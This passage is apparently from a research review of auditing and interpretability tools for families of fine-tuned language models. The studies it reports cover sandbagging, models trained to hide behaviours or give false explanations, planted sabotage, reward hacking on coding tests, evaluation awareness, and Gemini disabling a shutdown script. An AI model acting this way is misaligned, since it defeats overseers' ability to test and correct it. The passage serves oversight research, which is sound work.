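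The experiment also covered only one pair of models, and its measure of success compared the wording of two machine-written descriptions, either of which could be wrong. The map that worked better was a form of regression, whereas Puri and colleagues found that a kind of rotation worked best. No standard method yet exists for connecting a new model to an existing reader.

### Learning from experiments on the model

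The readers above learn mainly from text and activations. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a plan published in July 2026 by the non-profit research group Transluce, proposes training an AI system, the oversight model, on the results of experiments. Each experiment would involve prompting, steering or fine-tuning a "subject model" and measuring what happens. After training on enough experiments, the oversight model should be able to predict the results of new ones and suggest experiments that reveal a problem.

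Each experiment is a short program. One program tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It generates 20 tasks and gives each to the subject model twice, once with a label marking it as a safety evaluation. A second language model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. The program then records whether the unlabelled answers scored more than 1.5 points higher on average, and adds a description of the tasks.

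The oversight model learns by predicting what comes next, and each record gives the result before the description. The model must therefore learn to infer what kind of task causes a given gap in scores. An overseer could later enter "the gap exceeds 1.5" and get suggestions for where the subject model might be sandbagging. Anyone with access to the subject model could check those suggestions by running the program on them.

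This answers one of the main criticisms of Activation Oracles, because a wrong suggestion fails when someone runs the code. Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be "wrong", since it records what the programs produced. The records are accurate, but a program can still measure the wrong thing. For example, the model rating the answers might make mistakes, or the safety label might make the subject model more cautious without it intending to underperform.

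Running the code can also confirm only the problems that the oversight model proposes. If it proposes none, the subject model may be safe or the oversight model may have missed something. A comment on an earlier Transluce post, *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, raises the related difficulty of training such systems for problems that are hard to verify, such as cheating subtle enough to fool expert programmers.

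Transluce wants to write about 100,000 programs, many of them based on experiments in published papers, and run each on about 10,000 inputs. This would produce a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens of training data. Transluce intends to start with about 10,000 records and models of 1 to 8 billion weights, and to expand only if the early results are good.

### Retraining for a new subject model

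All the plan's experiments use one subject model, and the plan includes no procedure for moving to another. A laboratory could reuse the programs and most of the inputs, but it would need new results because the oversight model learns from them. The sandbagging program takes 40 answers from the subject model each time it runs, so 10,000 inputs would require 400,000 answers for that program alone. Repeating the whole collection for each of thousands of variants would be infeasible.

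A laboratory may not need to repeat all of this work for a close relative. The oversight model would already know how to interpret the programs and what language models generally do, and most of the parent's results would probably still hold. The laboratory could rerun a small sample on the variant and train the oversight model further on any results that had changed. This would work best when fine-tuning had changed the variant's behaviour broadly, because a small sample would probably miss a change confined to a rare situation.

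Transluce plans to test whether learning about one kind of experiment helps with another. The same approach would work for subject models. Researchers could train the oversight model on experiments with several members of a family, then measure how many new results it needs before it can predict another member accurately. Without that measurement, we can't know whether m is a hundredth of C or most of it.

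### Predicting what fine-tuning will do

The plan suggests another way to handle variants, because the programs can fine-tune the subject model. One example program looks for training data with unexpected side effects. It fine-tunes the model on a candidate dataset, then checks for a behaviour that appears in less than 1 per cent of the training examples but more than 30 per cent of the responses to other prompts. An oversight model trained on many such experiments might predict a variant's faults from its training data before anyone makes the variant.

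Transluce has continued in this direction with *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*, listed on its *Research* page as published on 6 November 2026. A scaling law describes how performance changes with the amount of data or computation. Such a law would help overseers of a large family judge whether putting more data or computation into a predictor could replace some of the work of examining each variant.

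In *Predictive data debugging*, the interpretability company Goodfire reports results on a similar task. Before a model was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Goodfire predicted which behaviours the training would make more or less common. Its predictions had an R² of 0.9, which means they accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in what the model learned. This is impressive, but a predictor can do well across many behaviours and still be wrong about the most important one.

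Prediction could help a company decide which of its planned variants to examine closely. It is less useful to outsiders, who often have a variant's weights but not its training data. Someone who tampers with a variant can also publish a harmless dataset in place of the real one, and a prediction based on it would not describe the actual variant.

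## The view that sharing is unnecessary

The case for carried dictionaries, crosscoders and reader models rests on the assumption that overseers cannot afford to analyse every variant separately. But AI agents may soon do that analysis at a price overseers can pay, ordinary tests may be enough for most models, and developers may be able to build models that are readable from the start. If any of these ideas worked, it would remove a premise of the argument for sharing, though most of the research behind them is not about model families.

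### Auditing agents

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, proposes automating the auditor so that audits can keep pace with new models.

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model, the target, using a set of tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe one that works like this:

1. The agent talks to the target and records what it notices in a research log.
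2. It lists hidden behaviours that could explain its observations.
3. It picks a tool, such as a steering vector or a forced opening to the target's answer, and tests the ideas on its list.
4. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it reports its ten best guesses. Another language model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour.

One of Anthropic's agents had to find the hidden goal of a model that human teams had investigated earlier. In one example, an interpretability tool led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and further questions confirmed this. The agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. A second agent wrote tests for a named behaviour, and 88 per cent of its attempts correctly separated models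 with the behaviour from those without it. A third held hundreds of conversations with each target and found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review what it flagged.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested their agent more widely. They made 56 variants of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some variants learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each variant 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

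The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It uses a second language model to write up to 100 varied passages, which the target continues as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that read or alter activations helped less, and some lowered the success rate. A steering vector meant to make the target more honest cut it to 22.3 per cent, partly because steered targets reported faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

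The average success rate was 22.2 per cent on the hardest variants, which had been trained on conversations and then given the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. No tool beat plain chat on these by more than about two percentage points. Even these rates overstate how well an overseer would do, because a run succeeds if any of the ten guesses is right, and an overseer who did not know the answer would have to check all ten. However, Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, and current agents would probably do better.

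Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues came closer to real practice in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results and classified all five correctly.

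The automated auditor's own summaries and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It detected the sabotage in individual conversations but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them, because even the harmless versions sometimes misbehaved. Treutlein and colleagues note that the auditor would have succeeded alone if the harmless versions had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Variants that outsiders fine-tune may well be as erratic, so people would still need to read some transcripts.

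That may be feasible. At two hours for every five models, reviewing 200 new Qwen derivatives a day would take 80 hours, or ten full-time reviewers. Models that conceal their behaviour would take longer to review.

### Whether falling prices apply to audits

Agents can also do some of the work that makes dictionaries expensive. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that drafts an explanation of a feature, tests it on new text and revises it over four rounds. This cost $0.006 per feature with a small language model and would cost less than $0.13 with a frontier model. Labelling a dictionary of 131,000 features would therefore cost between about $800 and $17,000.

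These prices are likely to fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. At 13-fold a year, an audit that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

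Audits will probably not become cheaper that quickly. Roodman and Bye measure the price of a fixed level of performance, but auditing a more capable target may require a more capable auditor. The auditor is also only part of the expense. Suppose an audit costs 100 units, of which 60 pay for the auditing agent, 20 for running the target and 20 for human review. If the agent's price falls 13-fold in a year and the other costs stay the same, the total is 4.6 + 20 + 20, or about 45 units. If the next target also costs four times as much to run, the total is 4.6 + 80 + 20, or about 105 units, slightly more than at the start. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article makes a similar point, that the price of finished work includes retries, checks and a person's approval.

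The estimate applies better to the many small variants already in circulation. A fine-tuned Llama model with eight billion weights stays the same size, so newer agents should be able to audit it for less money each year. Automation therefore weakens the infeasibility argument most for older and smaller models and least for new frontier models, although there are far fewer of those.

### Agents need tools that fit the model

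Cheaper agents still need tools to work with, such as a dictionary of the model's features. In Tan, He and colleagues' *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search a ready-made Gemma Scope dictionary for the feature that best matches a given concept in Gemma-2-9B-IT. For a new variant, somebody would have to train a dictionary or reuse the parent's, and reusing it is a form of sharing.

AuditBench itself relies on sharing in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues used a dictionary made for the original Llama model on all their variants. They computed steering vectors separately for each variant, because the same prompts produced different activation differences in each one. The dictionary helped little overall, but it did help with one variant that opposed AI regulation, which the agent identified in 8 of 16 runs with the dictionary and 1 of 16 without it.

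A poor fit between the dictionary and the variants could explain the weak results, but the agent also used good evidence badly, which a better fit would not have fixed. One variant cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The dictionary showed active features for the input and output formats of programming problems, yet the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

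This objection has limits, because not every tool needs fitting. The most successful tools in AuditBench used only text, and analysts can compute steering vectors or compare single neurons in each variant without training anything. An agent restricted to such tools could analyse every variant natively, but it would lose the dictionaries and natural language autoencoders that help in open-ended searches.

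### Testing every model and looking inside a few

Overseers can also avoid the problem of fit by relying on behaviour. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri, the basis of the automated auditor in the sabotage trial, starts from short written instructions for a scenario. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the target, inventing tools and their results where necessary, and a judge model scores the conversation for problems such as deception. This doesn't depend on how the target stores information, so the same instructions work on any chat model. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop targets from recognising the test. If such tests answer most questions, overseers need internal evidence only for the few models about which a specific doubt remains.

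Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave this approach some support in December 2025. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on specific safety problems, starting with the simplest method that might solve them. It recommended prompting a model and reading its written reasoning before trying anything more complicated, but it did not propose replacing internal methods with tests.

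One of its examples involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving mathematics problems in a computer environment. When the model learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning, without having to look at its activations, and found that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions came first. When they stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

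Internal methods were necessary in another of the team's examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did not beat the simpler steering vector at this task. The DeepMind team concluded that dictionaries are good for discovering the unexpected, but that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. A native probe also needs such a dataset.

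### When internal methods beat black-box ones

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured what internal evidence adds. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, each to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule based on one to four of ten facts. One rule might approve a risky request only if logging is off, oversight is low and the estimated risk is above 70. They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and another third to give a confident but false explanation based on unrelated facts, such as the user's trust score. The rest had no training in explaining themselves.

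An auditing system saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others. Sometimes it also had one extra kind of information. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
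| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Gradients measure how much the decision would change if the representation of each input fact changed slightly. Relevance patching, a related method, traces the decision back through the network and scores each fact's contribution. Both methods gave useful information whether or not the model's own explanations were true. But when those explanations were true, asking the model for them worked best.

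Zhong and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to control for what the model will say. Let *D* be the decisions the auditor has seen, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the output of the internal tool, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. The most that the tool can add to the best possible accuracy is

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

where *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* to someone who already knows *D*, *V* and *X*. If a true explanation already determines the decision, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help. An experiment in which models explain themselves truthfully can therefore make internal tools look useless, while one that never asks the models can make them look better than they are.

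The dictionary failed because its scores mostly reflected things other than the hidden rule. In a set of 80 models, whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but about 2 per cent or less of the variation in the dictionary methods' scores. A feature for logging may be active because the prompt mentions logging, even if logging doesn't affect the model's decision.

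The only internal methods that reliably helped were native ones that required no training. This matters for model families because gradients come from the variant itself, whereas the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and predated the fine-tuning. But the gains were modest, and all methods scored between 57 and 61 per cent on rules with four facts. An AI agent spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 versions of the auditing system, and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points. Small models with artificial rules may also be a poor guide to how an overseer would detect deception in a large model.

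### What tests leave out

If a variant misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, an audit of 2,100 typical conversations has an 81 per cent chance of missing it. Auditors improve their chances by testing situations where they expect trouble, but this only helps them find problems they have thought of.

Looking inside the model only partly removes this difficulty, because activations also depend on the input. AuditBench's dictionary and reader tools, which used 50 fixed prompts, failed to expose variants that gave uncritical praise only to Anthropic researchers. A black-box tool that had the target model write the user's messages revealed this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one variant and 14 of 16 on another, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

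A more serious problem with saving internal analysis for hard cases is that overseers have to know which cases are hard. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score could have been mistaken for good news, and a variant that recognises tests would seem to need no further analysis. The random sampling described earlier would help, as would running a few native probes on every variant, including those that pass the tests.

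### Models built to be interpretable

The tools described so far are meant to interpret a model after training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead make readability part of training. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-weight language model that fills in masked words in blocks of text.

Steerling has an extra component, the concept module, between the main network and the output layer. An ordinary model passes a vector *h* to the output layer, which gives each possible token *y* a score by taking the dot product of *h* with that token's own vector, *W*_y. The concept module first writes *h* as a sum of named concepts and a remainder. In outline:

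*h* = Σ *c*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + *r*

Here *c*ᵢ is how strongly concept *i* is active, *e*ᵢ is its vector, and *r* covers everything without a name. The token's score then splits into the same parts:

*h* · *W*_y = Σ *c*ᵢ(*e*ᵢ · *W*_y) + *r* · *W*_y

Suppose the model is scoring the word "goal". The concept "football" has strength 2 and adds 1.5 to the score per unit of strength, "business planning" has strength 0.5 and adds 2 per unit, and the remainder adds 0.5. The total is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. If an analyst switches "football" off at this point, the score falls to exactly 1.5. The parts always add up to the score the model uses, whereas a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction leaves an error.

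The names come from a labelling system called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues extracted tags from millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a model to label text with those concepts. That model labelled more than a trillion tokens, so Steerling could learn to match its concepts to the labels while it learned to predict text.

The researchers trained models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power, to measure its effect on capability. The module reduced capability by the same small amount at every scale. Larger models were also easier to interpret, since they predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. The module makes up 4 per cent of Steerling's weights and would make up less than 1 per cent of a frontier model's.

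Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Some of the gap could be due to this difference in computing power, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance. The controlled experiments are better evidence, although they used models much smaller than the largest current ones.

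A readable parent would help a family only if its descendants stayed readable. If fine-tuning leaves the concept module in place, the parts would still sum to the score, but the concept labels could become wrong. Steerling's developers kept the interpretability constraints throughout training, but someone who fine-tunes the model on ordinary text has no reason to. The concept labelled "football" could start to carry other information, or more of the computation could move into the remainder. Anyone with the weights could also remove the module.

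Overseers could check for such changes by labelling fresh text with Atlas and measuring how well a variant's concepts still match. This would take much less work than training a new dictionary, and would lower v, the cost of checking each variant in the earlier cost model. But overseers would still be sharing, because they would be reusing the parent's 33,000 names and checking that the names still apply.

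Another limit is that the module sits after the main network, so it shows which concepts contribute to the next token but not how the network selected them. A model with a hidden aim might produce an ordinary answer from ordinary concepts, with the aim affecting only which ones it used.

Existing models were not built this way. A developer could adopt the design for its next family, and a regulator could encourage it, but the Qwen derivatives already on Hugging Face would remain as they are.

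## Do models correspond where safety depends on it?

Overseers can share analysis between existing models only if those models correspond. Puri and colleagues transferred directions for gardening and other everyday topics from Gemma to Llama, and the directions kept most of their effect, so some correspondence clearly exists. But these topics matter little for oversight, and researchers who tried the same with refusal, backdoors and misalignment have reported conflicting results.

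### Conflicting reports

In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) successfully transferred steering vectors between models for two safety tasks, refusing harmful requests and removing backdoors. The models had at most 3 billion weights, according to *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), and the maps between them came from each task's own data. In an earlier post, Oozeer and colleagues reported a 96 per cent transfer rate for steering vectors between models of the same family, but this was an easy case because both models had been fine-tuned on the same backdoor data.

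Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models*, tested steering transfer across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to Armstrong and colleagues' summary, steering succeeded for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion weights and got worse below that size. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) lists the success rates as 71.0 per cent with a direction carried over from another model, 68.0 per cent with the model's own direction and 65.7 per cent at baseline. The carried directions' lead was not statistically significant, and the high baseline makes it hard to say how much any direction contributed.

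The most discouraging result comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned small models from four families on insecure code, after which they put code into answers where it did not belong. For each model, Syed computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's. Steering against a model's own direction cut the number of affected answers, out of 115, by 21 to 51. In three of the four families, random directions of the same length had almost no effect.

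Syed then used linear maps to carry each direction into the other three models. Six of the twelve carried directions worked, cutting the affected answers by 13 to 46. But for each of those six, at least one control direction, such as a random one, produced a reduction at least half as large. Syed concludes that the carried directions disrupt the target model generally rather than acting on the misalignment itself.

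This may be because the carried directions were too long. Random directions barely affected the Llama model when Syed compared them with its own direction, but they affected it strongly when Syed compared them with directions carried over from Qwen and Gemma. Syed always gave the random directions the same length as the direction under test, so the carried directions were probably much longer, and a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. The experiment therefore does not show whether a shorter carried direction would have been more specific.

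*Thinking in Different Spaces* tested a method that runs a question through a "teacher" model, translates the resulting activation with a linear map and puts it into a "student" model that answered the question wrongly. Across 20 teacher-student pairs, this corrected about 25 per cent of the wrong answers, both for factual questions and for school arithmetic. These figures are optimistic because they use the best of 128 combinations of layers and strength for each pair.

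The maps themselves failed outside the subject they were fitted on. Their *R*² there was negative, meaning that always predicting the average would have been more accurate. Maps fitted on factual questions averaged an *R*² of 0.34 on new factual questions and −3.83 on arithmetic. Maps fitted on arithmetic averaged −1.73 on factual questions. *R*² also had almost no correlation with the share of answers corrected, so a good fit did not guarantee a useful intervention.

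*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) questions whether models with similar activations reason alike. The researchers gave 800 problems to 16 models and trained a probe on each model to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When applied to other models, the probes were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang erased the information that the probes relied on, only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of the models' answers changed. The small effect reflects the usual limit of probes, which can detect information that a model does not use.

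Their other measurements give reason to be cautious about similarity scores. On a scale where 1 means two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern, the models averaged 0.875 in the layers before a decision became readable and 0.274 in the layers after it. Models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 against each other, while trained models scored 0.612 in the same comparison. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the shared transformer design. This weakens the case for the Platonic representation hypothesis. It also means that overseers need to test whether a tool carried from one model to another works, because a high similarity score cannot establish that.

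### A test across 110 pairs of models

In November 2026, Armstrong and colleagues published a much larger test of this kind. It used 11 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Every model served as a source for each of the others, which gives 110 ordered pairs. The researchers fitted a linear map for each pair on unlabelled prompts, then carried three tools from source to target:

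- **A refusal direction**, the average activation for 128 harmful requests minus the average for 128 harmless ones.
- **A correctness direction**, built from 50 labelled multiple-choice questions by subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. To answer a new question, the researchers picked the option that scored highest along this direction.
- **A sentiment probe**, built from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

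They tested the refusal direction by adding it to a model's activations and counting how many harmless requests the model then refused. They measured recovery as

*R* = (*E*_carried − *E*₀) / (*E*_native − *E*₀)

where *E*_carried is the result with the carried tool, *E*_native the result with the target's own tool and *E*₀ the result with neither. Suppose a model normally refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests, 82 per cent with its own direction added and 42 per cent with a carried one. Recovery is then (42 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 50 per cent.

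The results depended heavily on the text used to fit the map. The basic version used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subjects. Some versions added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool operates on, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests for the refusal direction. Others used only school mathematics. In the table, the first three results columns give recovery in per cent. ARC contains science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The last column gives the sentiment probe's accuracy, which was 89.5 per cent for native probes; chance is 50 per cent.

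| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| Task prompts only | 101 | 87 | 99 | 88.8 |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
| School mathematics only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary questions, carrying a random direction | 0 | −149 | −3 | 47.5 |

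A negative figure means the model chose correct answers less often with the tool than without it. Recovery slightly above 100 per cent means the carried direction did a little better than the native one at the strength tested. The carried refusal direction recovered 95 per cent over the full range of strengths.

Recovering refusal took very few extra prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests added to the ordinary questions, recovery averaged 102 per cent, and 97 per cent of the 500 runs reached at least 80 per cent. The weakest run reached 44 per cent, so an unlucky choice of prompts can still lower recovery. Recovery improved more gradually for correctness. On ARC, ten extra questions raised it from 16 to 43 per cent, and 200 raised it to 88 per cent.

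In one example, the researchers took the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B, added it to Llama-3.1-70B, and asked for three jobs related to computer programming. With the map from ordinary questions, Llama listed the jobs as usual, but with the map that included task prompts, it refused in the same words as it did under its own direction.

When the map used suitable prompts, neither family nor size made much difference to how well refusal directions carried over between models. Recovery averaged 102 per cent both within and between families, and Llama-3.2-1B's direction worked almost perfectly in a model 70 times as large. The two smallest targets recovered 97 and 102 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Agarwal's threshold of 1.7 billion weights. Random directions did almost nothing, so the effect was specific to the carried directions. On this evidence, models correspond closely enough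 to share a refusal direction if the map uses suitable prompts.

### Why the map's data matter

The ARC results suggest that suitable prompts need to produce the kind of activations a tool reads, and that covering the right subject may not be enough. The ordinary questions used to fit the map included 600 from ARC, but the map recovered only 16 per cent of the correctness direction's effect on ARC. That direction compares activations for a question followed by a possible answer, and the 600 prompts had no answers.

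Armstrong and colleagues make this precise with algebra. They write the source model's tool as a row of numbers, δ, and assume that the target's activations equal the source's multiplied by some matrix *A*, plus a constant and random noise. The target's own tool is then δ*A* on average.

The map has to estimate *A* from a limited set of prompts. Their fitting method, ridge regression, shrinks the estimate along directions in which those prompts hardly vary. If *s* measures the variation along one of the data's main directions and λ is the strength of the penalty, the shrinking factor is

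*s* / (*s* + λ)

Let *S* be the matrix that applies all these factors. The carried tool is δ*SA* on average, whereas the native tool is δ*A*. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that survives the shrinking:

*c* = ‖δ*S*‖ / ‖δ‖

A score of 1 means that the data fully cover the tool, and 0 means that the prompts never vary along it. The angle θ between the carried and native tools then satisfies

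sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − *c*²)

where κ = ‖*A*‖‖δ‖ / ‖δ*A*‖, and ‖*A*‖ is the most that *A* can stretch any vector relative to its length.

In the proof, the shrinking keeps a fraction *s*/(*s* + λ) of the tool along each main direction and removes the rest, λ/(*s* + λ). The squares of these fractions add up to at most 1, so over all directions the removed part has a length of at most ‖δ‖√(1 − *c*²). This part is the error, and multiplying by *A* can stretch it by a factor of at most ‖*A*‖. The bound follows because the sine of the angle is at most the resulting error's length divided by the native tool's length, ‖δ*A*‖.

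Consider the simplest case, in which the two models have identical spaces, so κ is 1. A refusal direction is (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the second number tracks whether a request is harmful. Ordinary questions are nearly all harmless, so they vary a lot along the first number and very little along the second. With λ = 1, let *s* be 99 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The shrinking factors are 0.99 and 0.2, and the carried tool is

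(0.8 × 0.99, 0.6 × 0.2) = (0.792, 0.12)

The carried tool's length is about 0.80, so *c* is about 0.80. The native tool points 37 degrees above the first axis and the carried tool only 9 degrees above it, an error of about 28 degrees, which is within the 37 degrees the bound allows. The researchers can rescale the carried tool to its proper length, but that does not correct its angle, and most of the part that concerns harm is still missing.

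If we add some harmful requests that raise *s* for the second number from 0.25 to 9, its factor rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The carried tool becomes (0.792, 0.54), *c* rises to 0.96 and the error falls below 3 degrees. The new prompts only have to make the second number vary, so they don't need labels.

In real pairs of models, κ can be large when *A* shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other vectors. With κ = 3, even a coverage score of 0.95 allows an error of 70 degrees. The argument also assumes a linear relationship between the models. The experiments support that assumption where the map has data, since a non-linear map improved *R*² by only about 0.05.

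Over more than 16,000 runs, higher coverage scores generally went with higher recovery. For refusal, runs that scored at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent. But no single threshold works for every tool, so an overseer with a new kind of tool would not know what score to require. With the map from ordinary questions, TruthfulQA had an average score of 0.64 and recovered 77 per cent, whereas refusal had a score of 0.88 and recovered only 54 per cent.

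### How far coverage explains the earlier results

Coverage explains well why maps fitted on one subject failed on another in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. They had taken those failures as evidence that models keep verbal and mathematical reasoning in separate parts of their activation space. In the new experiments, maps fitted on one of nine subjects averaged an *R*² of 0.48 on that subject and −1.94 on the others, while a single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47. The old maps had failed because they had no data from the other subject. When the researchers fitted a map on eight subjects, it scored −0.62 on the ninth, so a broad mixture of text does not guarantee coverage of something new.

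Oozeer and colleagues' success also fits, since they trained their maps on data from each task. It is less clear whether Syed's results fit. Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts and at the final layer, where Armstrong and colleagues found that maps predict activations less accurately than at middle layers. Poor coverage could have contributed, but nobody has repeated the experiment with more data, and a misalignment direction may be harder to transfer between models than a refusal direction.

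Results also depend on the mapping method. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) transferred refusal directions from a small Llama model to other models. Its own method did best when the targets were other Llama models, but did much worse with Qwen targets, where rival methods sometimes succeeded. Puri and colleagues got their best results with a rotation, a simple linear map, but in *Thinking in Different Spaces* a rotation predicted activations worse than a map fitted on shuffled data. So if one method fails, an overseer learns little about whether the models correspond.

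For a fixed set of prompts, coverage is almost no help in predicting which source model will work best. Armstrong and colleagues offer another test that needs no labels. They replaced the target's activation with the map's prediction of it and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. With the ordinary map, choosing the source that caused the smallest change raised average refusal recovery from 54 to 67 per cent. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80 per cent.

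A more serious weakness is that the coverage score comes almost entirely from the source model, so it could be just as high for a target that lacks the behaviour. The averages above do not test this, because recovery is meaningful only when the native tool has an effect. Mistral-7B, for instance, refused only 9 per cent of harmful requests, so the researchers left it out as a target for refusal.

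A direction found in one model can also fail in another for reasons other than mismatched coordinates. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same Olmo model, one on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical copy's own misalignment direction made it behave better, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction from it made it behave worse. Because both copies came from the same model, the failure was not caused by translating between unrelated spaces. The similar misbehaviour apparently involved a different direction in each copy, so even a perfect map between them would have transferred the wrong one.

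### When carrying a tool saves work

An overseer with 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests can build a refusal direction directly in each target model, without carrying one over from another model. Armstrong and colleagues did this with the same requests, and the direction recovered 97 per cent of the full native effect, against 103 per cent for the carried direction in that comparison. The carried direction's success is evidence that the models share a mechanism, but carrying it saves no labelling.

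Carrying helped more with the other two tools. The carried correctness direction for ARC performed about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. A sentiment probe carried with the help of ten unlabelled reviews was nine points more accurate than one built from ten labelled reviews. This advantage disappears once enough labels are available, and on ARC a direction built from 200 labelled questions was clearly better than the carried one.

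Transferring a tool from one model to another also saves less labelling than it seems to, because overseers can reuse the same labelled text to build a separate tool for each model. Transfer saves labelling mainly when an overseer has the finished direction but not the examples used to find it, or when the labels come from a model's own behaviour.

Labels for unsafe actions, for example, depend on the model. A well-behaved model rarely takes such actions, so there may be too few to compute a direction. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied tool-using models, which sometimes refuse a harmful request in words but still call the tool that would carry it out. They found a direction associated with unsafe tool calls in smaller models, then transferred it to larger models in the same family using maps fitted only on harmless prompts. Steering against this direction reduced unsafe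 calls by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B.

This is encouraging, since harmless prompts are easy to collect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Language models judged which calls were unsafe, and the reduction in the Llama model ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge. In another test on that model, a direction computed from shuffled labels changed its behaviour more than the carried direction did. Random directions had changed it by less than two points, so they were a much weaker control. Armstrong and colleagues compared their tools only with random directions, some of which they passed through the map, so shuffled labels would be a stricter check on their results too.

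The same correspondence can serve misuse, because knowing how a safeguard works in one model can help someone to weaken it in another.

### Dangers that are hard to locate

To get good coverage, overseers have to know which inputs a tool operates on before they transfer it to another model. This is easy for refusal, because anyone can collect harmful requests. The prompts don't have to match exactly, since similar ones from other datasets still recovered 88 per cent of the effect. Good coverage is much harder to get for a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

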